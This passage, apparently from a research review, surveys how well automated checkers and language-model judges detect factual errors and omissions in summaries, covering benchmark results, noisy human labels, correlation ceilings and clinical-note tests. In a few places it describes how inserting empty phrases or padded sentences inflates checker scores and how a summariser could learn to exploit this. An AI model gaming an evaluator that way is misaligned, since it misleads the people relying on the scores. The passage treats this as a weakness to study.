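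Tang and colleagues found that splitting claims into atomic facts was not worth the extra checks. It required two to four times as many, raised GPT-4's average score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. But most of the benchmark's claims are already single sentences. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, splitting raised GPT-4's score from 66.7% to 70.1% and AlignScore's from 52.4% to 65.6%, although it lowered MiniCheck's. Splitting a whole summary into sentences therefore looks worthwhile for most checkers, but splitting the sentences further usually doesn't.

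Balanced accuracy measures only yes-or-no verdicts. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tests whether scores fall as answers to questions contain more planted errors. The correlation between the amount of error and the score, ideally −1, was −0.63 for a small prompted judge, Gemma 3 4B, and −0.82 for a method that added an entailment classifier to the larger Gemma 3 12B. The models differ in size, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

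### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can suit different purposes. Do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracies were 73.3% and 73.8%, too close to show which was better, but Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra 14.1%. GPT-6 Astra did little or no reasoning before most of its answers, because the researchers used a low-effort setting and a prompt that asked only for a verdict. A higher-effort setting made almost no difference under the same prompt, and the researchers did not try a prompt that invited the model to reason.

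Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found an even sharper contrast on 2,675 texts written from supplied sources. Perplexity's decision model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. The decision model missed 31.5% of the texts with errors and wrongly flagged 3.2% of those without. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%.

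At those rates, if 10 summaries in 100 contained an error, GPT-6 Sol would flag about nine of the 10 bad summaries and 26 of the 90 good ones. The decision model would flag about seven bad ones and three good ones. GPT-6 Sol is better suited to a memory where a mistake could lead to deleted records and someone has time to review the flags. The decision model is more practical when there is little time for review.

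Asking a judge how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Across five kinds of error, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, including 69% of its mistakes.

### Do the scores measure accuracy or wording?

A checker can agree with human labels by relying on clues that merely tend to accompany errors, such as unfamiliar words. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether six metrics do this: QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval and a prompted judge. UniEval is a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards.

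Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, including the words and names shared with the source, the similarity of the sentences' embeddings, and how much shorter the summary was than the source. The classifier couldn't check facts, but it was often right. They called a summary easy if the classifier was right with high confidence, hard if it was wrong with high confidence, and in between if the classifier was uncertain.

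Every metric had a lower AUC on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. QuestEval and SummaC fell sharply even on the medium group, while the trained checkers and the judge did better there but still did poorly on the hard group. Some decline is built into this test, because a summary counts as hard when its surface features suggest the wrong label. Summaries with mistaken human labels are also likely to end up in the hard group. The size of the decline therefore reflects more than a metric's reliance on surface features.

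A second test avoids much of this difficulty by changing the summary and measuring how the score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries with errors and versions that people had corrected with minimal edits. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in ways meant to preserve their accuracy, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering them. A good metric's score should change after the corrections but not after the rewrites.

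QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after corrections. SummaC, AlignScore and UniEval were oversensitive to harmless edits, and some scores changed more after these edits than after real corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences rephrased with "not", even when the meaning was the same. The prompted language-model judge reliably scored corrected versions higher, and its scores changed little after the other edits.

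Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to an incorrect summary raised most scores, often by as much as correcting the error did. This can happen when a metric averages over sentences. For example, three sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, and adding a copied sentence with a score of 1 raises the average to 0.73. The share of supported claims has gone up, but the error is still there. Padding an agent's summary with safe statements would raise its score in the same way.

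Empty phrases also raised the trained checkers' scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document discusses". Adding either this fragment or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by roughly 0.1 to 0.15. This was about as much as a factual correction raised them, and often more than replacing a small summarising model with a much stronger one did. The language-model judge's scores hardly changed.

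In one of the more striking examples, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 and 0.76 to the same claim followed by the empty assertion. The assertion scored 0.93 by itself, so averaging the two scores would give only 0.63 and can't explain all of the increase. MiniCheck's score for a claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below its pass mark. Few summaries contain such phrases by accident, but a summariser trained to get high scores from one of these checkers could learn to add them.

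### When the source contradicts the judge's own knowledge

The prompted judge was the most robust of the six, but facts that a language model learned in training can affect its verdict even when it is told to use only the source.

Ramprasad and Wallace measured this with claims from Wikipedia, altered versions of those claims, and articles rewritten to agree with the altered versions. An ordinary article supports only the true claim, while a rewritten article supports only the altered one. The judge should do equally well in both cases.

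| Source | Supported claim | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claim scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article | True | False | 0.2% of cases |
| Rewritten article | False | True | 3.1% of cases |

The judge still ranked the claims correctly about 97% of the time with the rewritten articles. However, the percentages count only complete reversals. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed sharply, so a fixed pass mark could let through more errors than expected from the 3.1% reversal rate. Current judges may have different rates from GPT-4o-mini.

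This weakness matters for an agent's memory because much of what the memory holds is private or has changed since the judge's training. Purely private facts are probably safer. For the retry limit in Dana's project, for example, no model has learned a competing value that could override the one in the conversation. The risk is higher when a private fact departs from the usual pattern. If the Oslo office, unlike most of Norway, wrote the month before the day, a summary that gave the usual Norwegian order would be wrong but would look right to a judge that relied on general knowledge. The same could happen if a software library changed a default setting after the judge's training and the summary gave the old one.

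A summarising model with similar training may tend to make the same substitution. If so, the judge would be worst at catching the errors the summariser was most likely to make, and a judge from the same model family would offer little protection.

### Long documents

Most of these tests use fairly short sources, but an agent's history can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, November 2025) tested six metrics on human-written summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. The sources averaged between about 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. The metrics were AlignScore, MiniCheck-7B, UniEval, both versions of SummaC, and BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model is to generate the summary from the source.

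GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning: paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, replacing words with synonyms, reducing the range of vocabulary, rephrasing statements with negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. AlignScore was among the least stable metrics. Its average for the legal summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing. MiniCheck stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 on the same summaries for every edit except negation.

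Rewriting sentences with negation lowered MiniCheck's average score from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues count this as a failure to recognise equivalent statements, but many of the rewrites were not equivalent, so at least some of the low scores were correct. In their published example, a sentence stating that certain programs learn from observations became one stating that they do not. An entailment classifier found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, compared with at most about 5% for the other edits.

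The experiment also varied how much of the source each metric received. For each summary sentence, a program retrieved the most similar source sentences, together with zero, one or two neighbours on each side. The metric scored the summary sentence against each of these passages and kept the best result. These are the average scores for the unedited legal summaries:

| Metric | No neighbours | One on each side | Two on each side |
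|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| SummaC, second version | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The summaries were identical in all three columns, so AlignScore's rise from 0.36 to 0.64 came entirely from the extra context. MiniCheck-7B can process about 32,000 tokens at once, and it averaged 0.84 when given the full judgments. More context didn't always raise scores, since MiniCheck's score for the computer science summaries fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Nobody had labelled the summaries for accuracy, so higher scores don't prove that the checking improved. Higher scores are plausible for the legal judgments, though, because experts' summaries of them should mostly be accurate.

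For the stories and judgments, general statements that resembled many parts of the source tended to score lower, probably because their evidence was scattered. In an agent's history, one message may be enough to support "The import program retries a failed import up to 7 times", but "The team rejected MongoDB after considering the alternatives" could depend on a dozen messages from different days. If the search finds only some of those messages, a correct summary will get a low score.

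## How reliable are the human judgements that metrics are tested against?

Human judgements of faithfulness are reliable enough to identify a very bad metric, but often too noisy to rank the good ones. People overlook errors and disagree about what counts as one. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had language models re-label 160 of the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. Two experts then re-judged the disputed cases and concluded that 16.9% of the original labels were wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that 6.7% of 1,749 claims from 14 test sets had the wrong label and another 9.1% were too ambiguous to label definitively. A low correlation between a metric and human labels can therefore result from bad labels as well as from a bad metric.

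### How disagreement limits a correlation

In statistics, the reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance, or spread, that comes from real differences between the items:

Reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Nobody can observe the true scores, so researchers estimate reliability by repeating the measurement, for example by asking a second group of people to score the same summaries. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, a study of psychological tests, give the standard formula for how noise weakens a correlation:

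Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of metric)

Noise in human scores lowers a metric's observed correlation with them. For example, a metric might correlate at 0.80 with noise-free human scores and always give the same summary the same score, so that its own reliability is 1. If one person scores each summary with a reliability of 0.49, the observed correlation is 0.80 × √0.49 = 0.56, and even a perfect metric would reach only 0.70. A metric with a true correlation of 0.56 would get the same result if the human scores were noise-free. If the first metric were a language-model judge whose scores varied between runs, with a reliability of 0.81, its observed correlation would drop to 0.50.

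Averaging several people's scores makes them more reliable because their errors partly cancel out. With three equally reliable people whose errors are independent, reliability rises to (3 × 0.49) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.49) = 0.74. A perfect metric would then reach 0.86, and the metric in the example would reach 0.69.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the ceiling directly from the annotations. It picks one person's answer for each item at random, correlates those answers with the pooled judgement, and averages the result over 1,000 repetitions. This estimate is useful, but a metric can exceed it because one person's answers are noisy too. In the example, a single annotator would correlate at 0.81 with the average of all three, below a perfect metric's 0.86.

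Researchers can also rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but this works badly when the scores are very noisy. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated noisy psychological tasks with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that errors are random, but annotators can all miss the same subtle mistake and so agree perfectly on a wrong label.

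Agreement depends heavily on who the annotators are. Nahum and colleagues measured it with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their two experts had a kappa of 0.49 on the cases they re-judged, and 0.85 after they discussed their differences. Crowd workers with little screening and no special training had a kappa of 0.07 on a broader sample.

Noisy labels can also make a metric look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (2024) reports that when people are unsure about many of the items, a model's labels can seem to match the majority as well as people match each other. On items that people label consistently, the model agrees with them much less than they agree with each other. A claim that a judge is "as good as a human" is therefore more convincing if it holds for those items.

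### Whole systems and single summaries

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) describes two ways to correlate a metric's scores with human scores. For a summary-level correlation, researchers correlate the scores across summarisation systems for each article, then average the results over all articles. For a system-level correlation, they first average each system's metric scores and human scores over all articles, then correlate the averages.

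The two can give opposite answers, as in this invented example:

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's scores, System A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| People's scores, System B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Metric's scores, System A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Metric's scores, System B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

People and the metric both rate System A higher on average, so the system-level correlation is 1. But for every article, the metric gives the higher score to the summary that people rated lower, so the summary-level correlation is −1. A correlation computed from only two systems is always 1 or −1, but averaging can hide a metric's mistakes on individual summaries in larger tests too.

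System-level correlations are also imprecise, because most tests include few systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, calculated a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between ROUGE-2 and the experts' ratings of relevance across SummEval's 16 systems. The small number of systems is as much of a problem for ratings of consistency.

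Easy comparisons between good and bad systems also make a metric look more reliable. In the papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed, new systems beat earlier ones by an average of only 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. When systems differed by less than that, their ROUGE-1 rankings had almost no correlation with human rankings. The human rankings were also unstable. When the researchers simulated repeating the human evaluation with a different sample of articles, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.8 to 0.85 at best. For 16 systems, a correlation of 0.8 means that the two rankings order 12 of the 120 pairs differently.

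### Test sets with few errors or weak models

Reliability also falls when the summaries are too similar in accuracy. If the error variance is 1 and the true variance is 4, reliability is 0.80 and a perfect metric can reach a correlation of at most 0.89 with the human judgements. If most summaries are accurate and the true variance is only 0.5, equally careful annotators produce a reliability of 0.33, and a perfect metric can reach at most 0.58.

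All three experts gave the top score for consistency to 81.6% of the summaries in SummEval, according to figures in Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* This probably accounts for some of the low correlations on SummEval.

Many test sets are also out of date. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists one whose summaries come from BART and PEGASUS, and another that uses small versions of T5 and GPT-2, all far weaker than current models. *References Matter* (2025) compared metrics that use human-written references on SummEval, which predates large language models, and on GUMSum, whose summaries come from four such models. Correlations for single summaries were weak on SummEval and generally weaker on GUMSum. Good summaries differ less from each other, which limits how high the correlations can be, and newer models may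 also make mistakes that are harder to spot. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends continually collecting new human judgements of the best current systems.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can avoid some of the noise by adding errors to summaries themselves, so that they know which summary is worse. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, used this method to test metrics against five conditions:

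| Condition | What a valid metric must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Score a summary between an unrelated one and a correct one | Use a random summary as the lower limit and the human-written reference as the upper |
| Sensitivity | Give lower scores to less accurate summaries | Add one, two or three errors to the reference |
| Robustness | Respond to different types of error | Test errors in names and other entities separately from the rest |
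| Generality | Meet the other conditions on different kinds of text | Use XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a collection of written dialogues |
| Human correlation | Agree with people's judgements | Annotate 250 model-written summaries from XSum and 250 from the dialogues |

ROUGE-L, measured against the source, failed on XSum. Its average score rose from 9.42 to 9.55 as the number of non-entity errors rose from one to three, and the correct reference scored lower still, at 9.32. BERTScore did well on the planted errors, with a correlation of −1.00 between the number of errors and the average score. On model-written summaries, however, its correlation with the amount of error was only −0.17 for XSum and 0.03 for the dialogues.

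Noisy labels may explain part of that gap, but the −1.00 was also easy to get. It came from just three averages, and any steady decline, however small, produces a correlation near −1. BERTScore's average fell from 83.53 with one wrong entity to 83.21 with three, while an unrelated summary scored 80.08. Differences in wording between real summaries could easily outweigh such a small drop. Testing with planted errors can therefore rule out a bad metric but can't show that a metric works in practice.

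The upper limit is also doubtful for XSum, because a faithful model-written summary may deserve a higher score than a reference with unsupported claims.

### Claims that need outside knowledge

Some labels are noisy because the instructions don't tell annotators how much outside knowledge they may use. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and adds that he collected his sixth in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans would probably call the claim supported because they know that the winner receives a green jacket, but other readers might not.

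Ding and colleagues call a claim "Out-Dependent" if the source supports it only when combined with outside knowledge. If the conversation about Dana's project mentioned only PostgreSQL, a summary's claim that the team had chosen an open-source database would be Out-Dependent. They label a sentence "Ambiguous" if it has several readings that call for different labels. For example, if a factory is described as having moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", 2007 could be the date of the protests or of the move.

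They used these categories to label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. One graduate student labelled each sentence and another reviewed it. The students had to cite a web page for any claim they marked Out-Dependent. They judged 74% of the sentences faithful, 15% unfaithful, 9% Out-Dependent and under 1% Ambiguous. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and 16% fell into the two uncertain categories. A yes-or-no test could therefore give GPT-5 an error rate from 6% to 22%, depending on how its annotators treated the uncertain sentences.

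Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the checkers' mistakes, though. With the uncertain sentences removed, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences. MiniCheck-7B scored 60.8% and missed 74%. GPT-5's score may be slightly too high, because it was one of five models that helped the annotators find possible mistakes in their labels.

### Do benchmarks understate the models?

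If a human label is wrong, a judge that assesses the summary correctly is marked wrong. Atasoy and colleagues checked the labels on the 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries from QAGS and the 1,600 summaries from SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed each summary, gave a reason, and quoted the first unsupported phrase they found. At least one model disagreed with the existing label in 41 QAGS cases and 242 SummEval cases. Two of the researchers re-judged all 41 QAGS cases and the first 100 SummEval cases, and the team assumed that the other 142 would follow the same pattern.

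| | QAGS, old labels | QAGS, new labels | SummEval, old labels | SummEval, new labels (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

When both models' labels differed from the old label, the researchers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS cases and 55 of 63 SummEval cases. But they had seen the models' labels and reasons before deciding. If the researchers still disagreed after discussing a case, they settled it by majority vote, with each model's label counted as a vote.

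Good evidence shows that seeing a model's answer first can sway people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community discussions. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and the model scored significantly higher when the researchers graded it against the resulting labels. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking facts, so the effect on faithfulness labels could be smaller.

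An experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a faithfulness check. Participants judged AI-generated answers about science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. They had the full article, three relevant passages or a model's explanation of the answer. Those with the explanation caught fewer errors, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong. Atasoy and colleagues had the article itself, two models' opinions and the old label, so they were better placed to resist a bad argument.

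They sided with GPT-5 Mini in only four of the 22 cases where it alone disagreed with the label, so they didn't simply defer to the models. A quoted phrase may have influenced them more. The study's percentages imply that they found an error in 94 of the 101 cases where at least one model had quoted a suspect phrase, but in only 13 of the 40 where the old label alone indicated an error. This may be because the models were right, but it is also easier to agree that a phrase is wrong when someone has pointed to it.

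Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding both the old label and the models' prediction from their experts. They still found label errors in all four of their datasets, at rates of 6% to 21%. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth of nine, possibly because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

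These experts sided with the models in about 27 of 63 disputes (43%) over the BBC summaries. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, the figure was 83% when both models opposed the label. Hiding the verdicts may explain only part of that gap, because the studies also used different models and summaries.

Seo and colleagues also found that correcting labels changed the rankings, although their annotators did see the models' reasoning. MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth of nine models. In their CNN/DailyMail sample, the number of summaries labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after they corrected labels and removed ambiguous cases. Bad labels may therefore be one reason checkers score poorly on CNN/DailyMail.

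Benchmarks probably understate the performance of the better models, since the blind test also suggests this, but the size of the effect is uncertain. All three studies re-judged only cases where a model had disputed the label, so they could not find mistakes that the models and the original annotators shared. Blind checks of a random sample of the undisputed cases would show how common these shared mistakes are.

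## Why do accuracy checks miss what a summary leaves out?

Accuracy checks miss omissions because they only check claims that appear in the summary. If the summary of Dana's project kept only the date of the move, it would get a perfect score for faithfulness but a completeness of 1 in 8. Checking the date wouldn't reveal that the summary had left out the rule that the agent needs Dana's approval before deleting records.

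To notice missing facts, a checker has to start from the conversation, decide which facts the summary should contain, and then look for each one in the summary. Language models have trouble both with choosing the facts and with finding which ones are missing.

### Noticing a gap

Models can be poor at noticing missing text even when they don't have to judge what is important. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy from which a program had deleted about a tenth of the lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on the numbers and 87.3% on the poems but only 30.9% on the code changes, where no model scored above 40%. A simple program that compares the two texts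 could do the task perfectly.

The three models tested found added text much more easily than missing text. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines instead of deleting some, the models scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens of its input as it writes. The model can attend to the tokens of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens behind. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker at every gap, which raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9% to 83.3% and helped two weaker models even more. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where a line is missing. Markers can't help check a summary, since placing them requires knowing what is missing.

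These models are all old now. The leaderboard in AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has 2025 models at the top, so it doesn't show how much current models have improved.

### Deciding which omissions matter

A summary is supposed to leave out most of its source, so a list of everything missing would be useless. A checker needs a way to decide which facts are important, and even experts disagree about that.

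In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used doctors' past summaries to judge which information was important. They trained a model on records of 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes the doctor's own summary would cover. Their system picks the 100 sentences with the highest predictions and reports those that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians independently reviewed the system's top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. Of these candidates, 56% were judged real omissions by at least one clinician and 28% by both, with a kappa of 0.43 for agreement between them. For candidates picked by a general-purpose language model, the figures were 33% and 7%, with a kappa of 0.18.

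When the clinicians rejected a fact that the system had flagged as missing, they more often called it unimportant than already covered. So the system made more errors in choosing which facts mattered than in checking whether the summary included them. A model trained on past summaries can also learn to ignore facts that doctors habitually forget to include.

Language models disagree about importance too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details, with a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair of models reached 0.66 using a written rubric that defined critical, supporting and peripheral facts, but they also graded more facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. A clinician from outside the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades. Nine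 grades matched exactly and the other three were one step away.

Completeness can also look better than it is when a model chooses the key facts to check for. In *CREAM*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o check GPT-4's summaries of meetings. The summaries scored 57.9% for completeness against key facts from human-written summaries, but 88.5% against key facts that GPT-4o had picked from the transcripts. This may be partly because models have similar priorities. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 13 models largely agreed on what was important, but that their priorities correlated only weakly with people's. A model listing the key facts would then tend to pick the ones that another model had kept in its summary.

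### A test on clinical notes

Fox and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether judges notice omissions. The test concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three earlier audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and the study recommends the researchers' own method. But they published the benchmark, the judges' verdicts on it and the prompts.

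The test needed correct notes to compare with notes that had a known omission. Clinicians' notes were not reliable enough to serve as the correct ones. Language models compared 98 of them, from two public collections, with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. No person confirmed each finding, so the true numbers may be lower. A doctor can also have good reasons for leaving something out.

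The researchers therefore built their own pairs of notes in three steps:

1. A model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list.
2. A model corrected the existing note until it agreed with the main facts on the list, which produced the clean note.
3. A model made a copy of the clean note with a single error, by removing, adding or altering one fact.

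To check the first step, they applied it to consultations they had written themselves. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had listed. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, of which 298 have an omission and 202 have an added or altered fact. The main test used 495 of the 500 pairs.

The judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Eight designs covered every combination of three choices: whether to ask only about faithfulness or also about completeness, whether to request a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers.

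The main measure is how often a judge scores the flawed note below its clean counterpart, with each tie counting as half. If the flawed note scored lower in 30 of 100 pairs, the same in 60 and higher in 10, the result would be 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns of the table show how often each design flagged a note when it saw only that note.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Pairs with added or altered facts | Pairs with omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
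|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Verdict | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Verdict | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Verdict | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Verdict | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
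| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design recognised added or altered facts well, scoring 0.79 to 0.94, but was close to chance on omissions, scoring 0.50 to 0.63. Asking about completeness helped slightly when the judge's results for a note could be compared with those for its clean twin, but in practice there is no clean twin. On single notes, the question mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note, whether or not it had omissions. The two designs that flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

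Rewording the judge's prompt had a limited effect. Composo's production judge was instructed that omissions are not errors, and deleting that instruction didn't help. Explicitly telling the judge to report significant omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%. An automatic search for better prompts produced no gain that held up on new consultations.

Some of the weakness in detecting omissions is specific to GPT-5.4 and its settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with minimal reasoning, scored 0.683 on omissions and flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of clean notes. On a smaller set of pairs, letting GPT-5.4 reason at length raised its omission score from 0.570 to 0.670. Both judges were still far better at recognising added or altered facts than omissions.

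In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a different medical task. Three language models judged whether chatbots' answers to patients were complete, and their AUC against clinicians' judgements was between 0.49 and 0.66. Adding examples to the prompt made the models call more answers incomplete but didn't help them separate complete answers from incomplete ones. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only about a quarter of the time, so a reviewer can look for the wrong fact even when the model's verdict is correct.

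Unlike accuracy checks, people may be no worse at catching omissions than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. For Dana's project, a model would first list the facts in the conversation, including the approval rule. It would then check the summary for the rule that the agent needs Dana's approval before deleting a record, and find it missing. The model needs the original conversation to make the list, so the check has to run before the system discards the messages.

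In the full version, one model extracts the facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest for importance. The judge then decides whether each fact appears in the note fully, partly or not at all, and another model rechecks the facts that seem absent. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones.

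The final rule matters because an average would hide a missing fact. Each consultation has about 38 facts, so losing one barely changes the share that the note covers. That share averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On a smaller set of pairs, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while setting a minimum average caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms.

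Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its result on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Judging each fact in a similar list separately gave 0.786. The list alone seems to account for roughly a third of the improvement, though the 0.634 figure comes from a single run.

A cheaper version puts the whole procedure into one prompt and lets the model reason at length. The prompt tells the model to list the facts, check each one and score the note out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. Using the majority result of three runs, this method found 36.9% of the omissions with 6.2% false alarms. It costs about 5 cents a call, while the longer procedure costs about 45 cents a note. The longer procedure names the missing fact, but the single prompt returns only a score, so a person has to reread the note to find the problem.

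When a fact was missing from its main place in the note but stated again elsewhere, the first method caught none of the 57 cases and the second caught four. For an agent's memory, one surviving mention may be enough, so these cases matter less. Without them, the detection rates would be about 31% and 44%, so both methods would still miss most omissions.

The longer procedure also depends on the importance grades. Flagging missing supporting facts as well as critical ones would raise its detection rate to 59%, but it would then flag 36% of clean notes. A doctor on the research team regraded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag. The doctor considered only one of them critical at first, but six after looking at the context. In Dana's case, if the model graded the approval rule as supporting, the procedure would not flag its loss.

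Checking a summary against a list of facts also misses many false statements, because a summary can invent a backup and still contain every fact on the list. On pairs with added or altered facts, the longer procedure scored only 0.661, while the single prompt scored 0.978. The longer procedure therefore needs an ordinary faithfulness judge alongside it.

One reason for doubt is that the method closely resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark. They answer that a simpler version, which used different prompts and a list generated by the judge model itself, also did well on omissions, scoring 0.817. A doctor, again one of the researchers, also reviewed ten notes on which the longer procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the doctor agreed with the procedure on all ten.

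Results were less clear on real notes from three commercial scribes. The longer procedure flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which an earlier review had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's pass mark for these notes, it flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of those with no errors found, so anyone using it would need to set the pass mark on their own material.

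### Changing a fact in the source

A different approach tests whether the summary depends on a particular fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes that fact in the source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. In Dana's conversation, the test might change the approval rule so that the agent needs Omar's approval instead. A summary that says "Dana must approve deletions" should become less likely, while the probability of one that never mentions approval should barely change.

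The calculation uses log-probabilities, which are 0 for a token the model is certain of and increasingly negative for less likely ones:

Support = average log-probability of the summary's tokens, given the source

Dependence = support with the original source − average support with the altered sources

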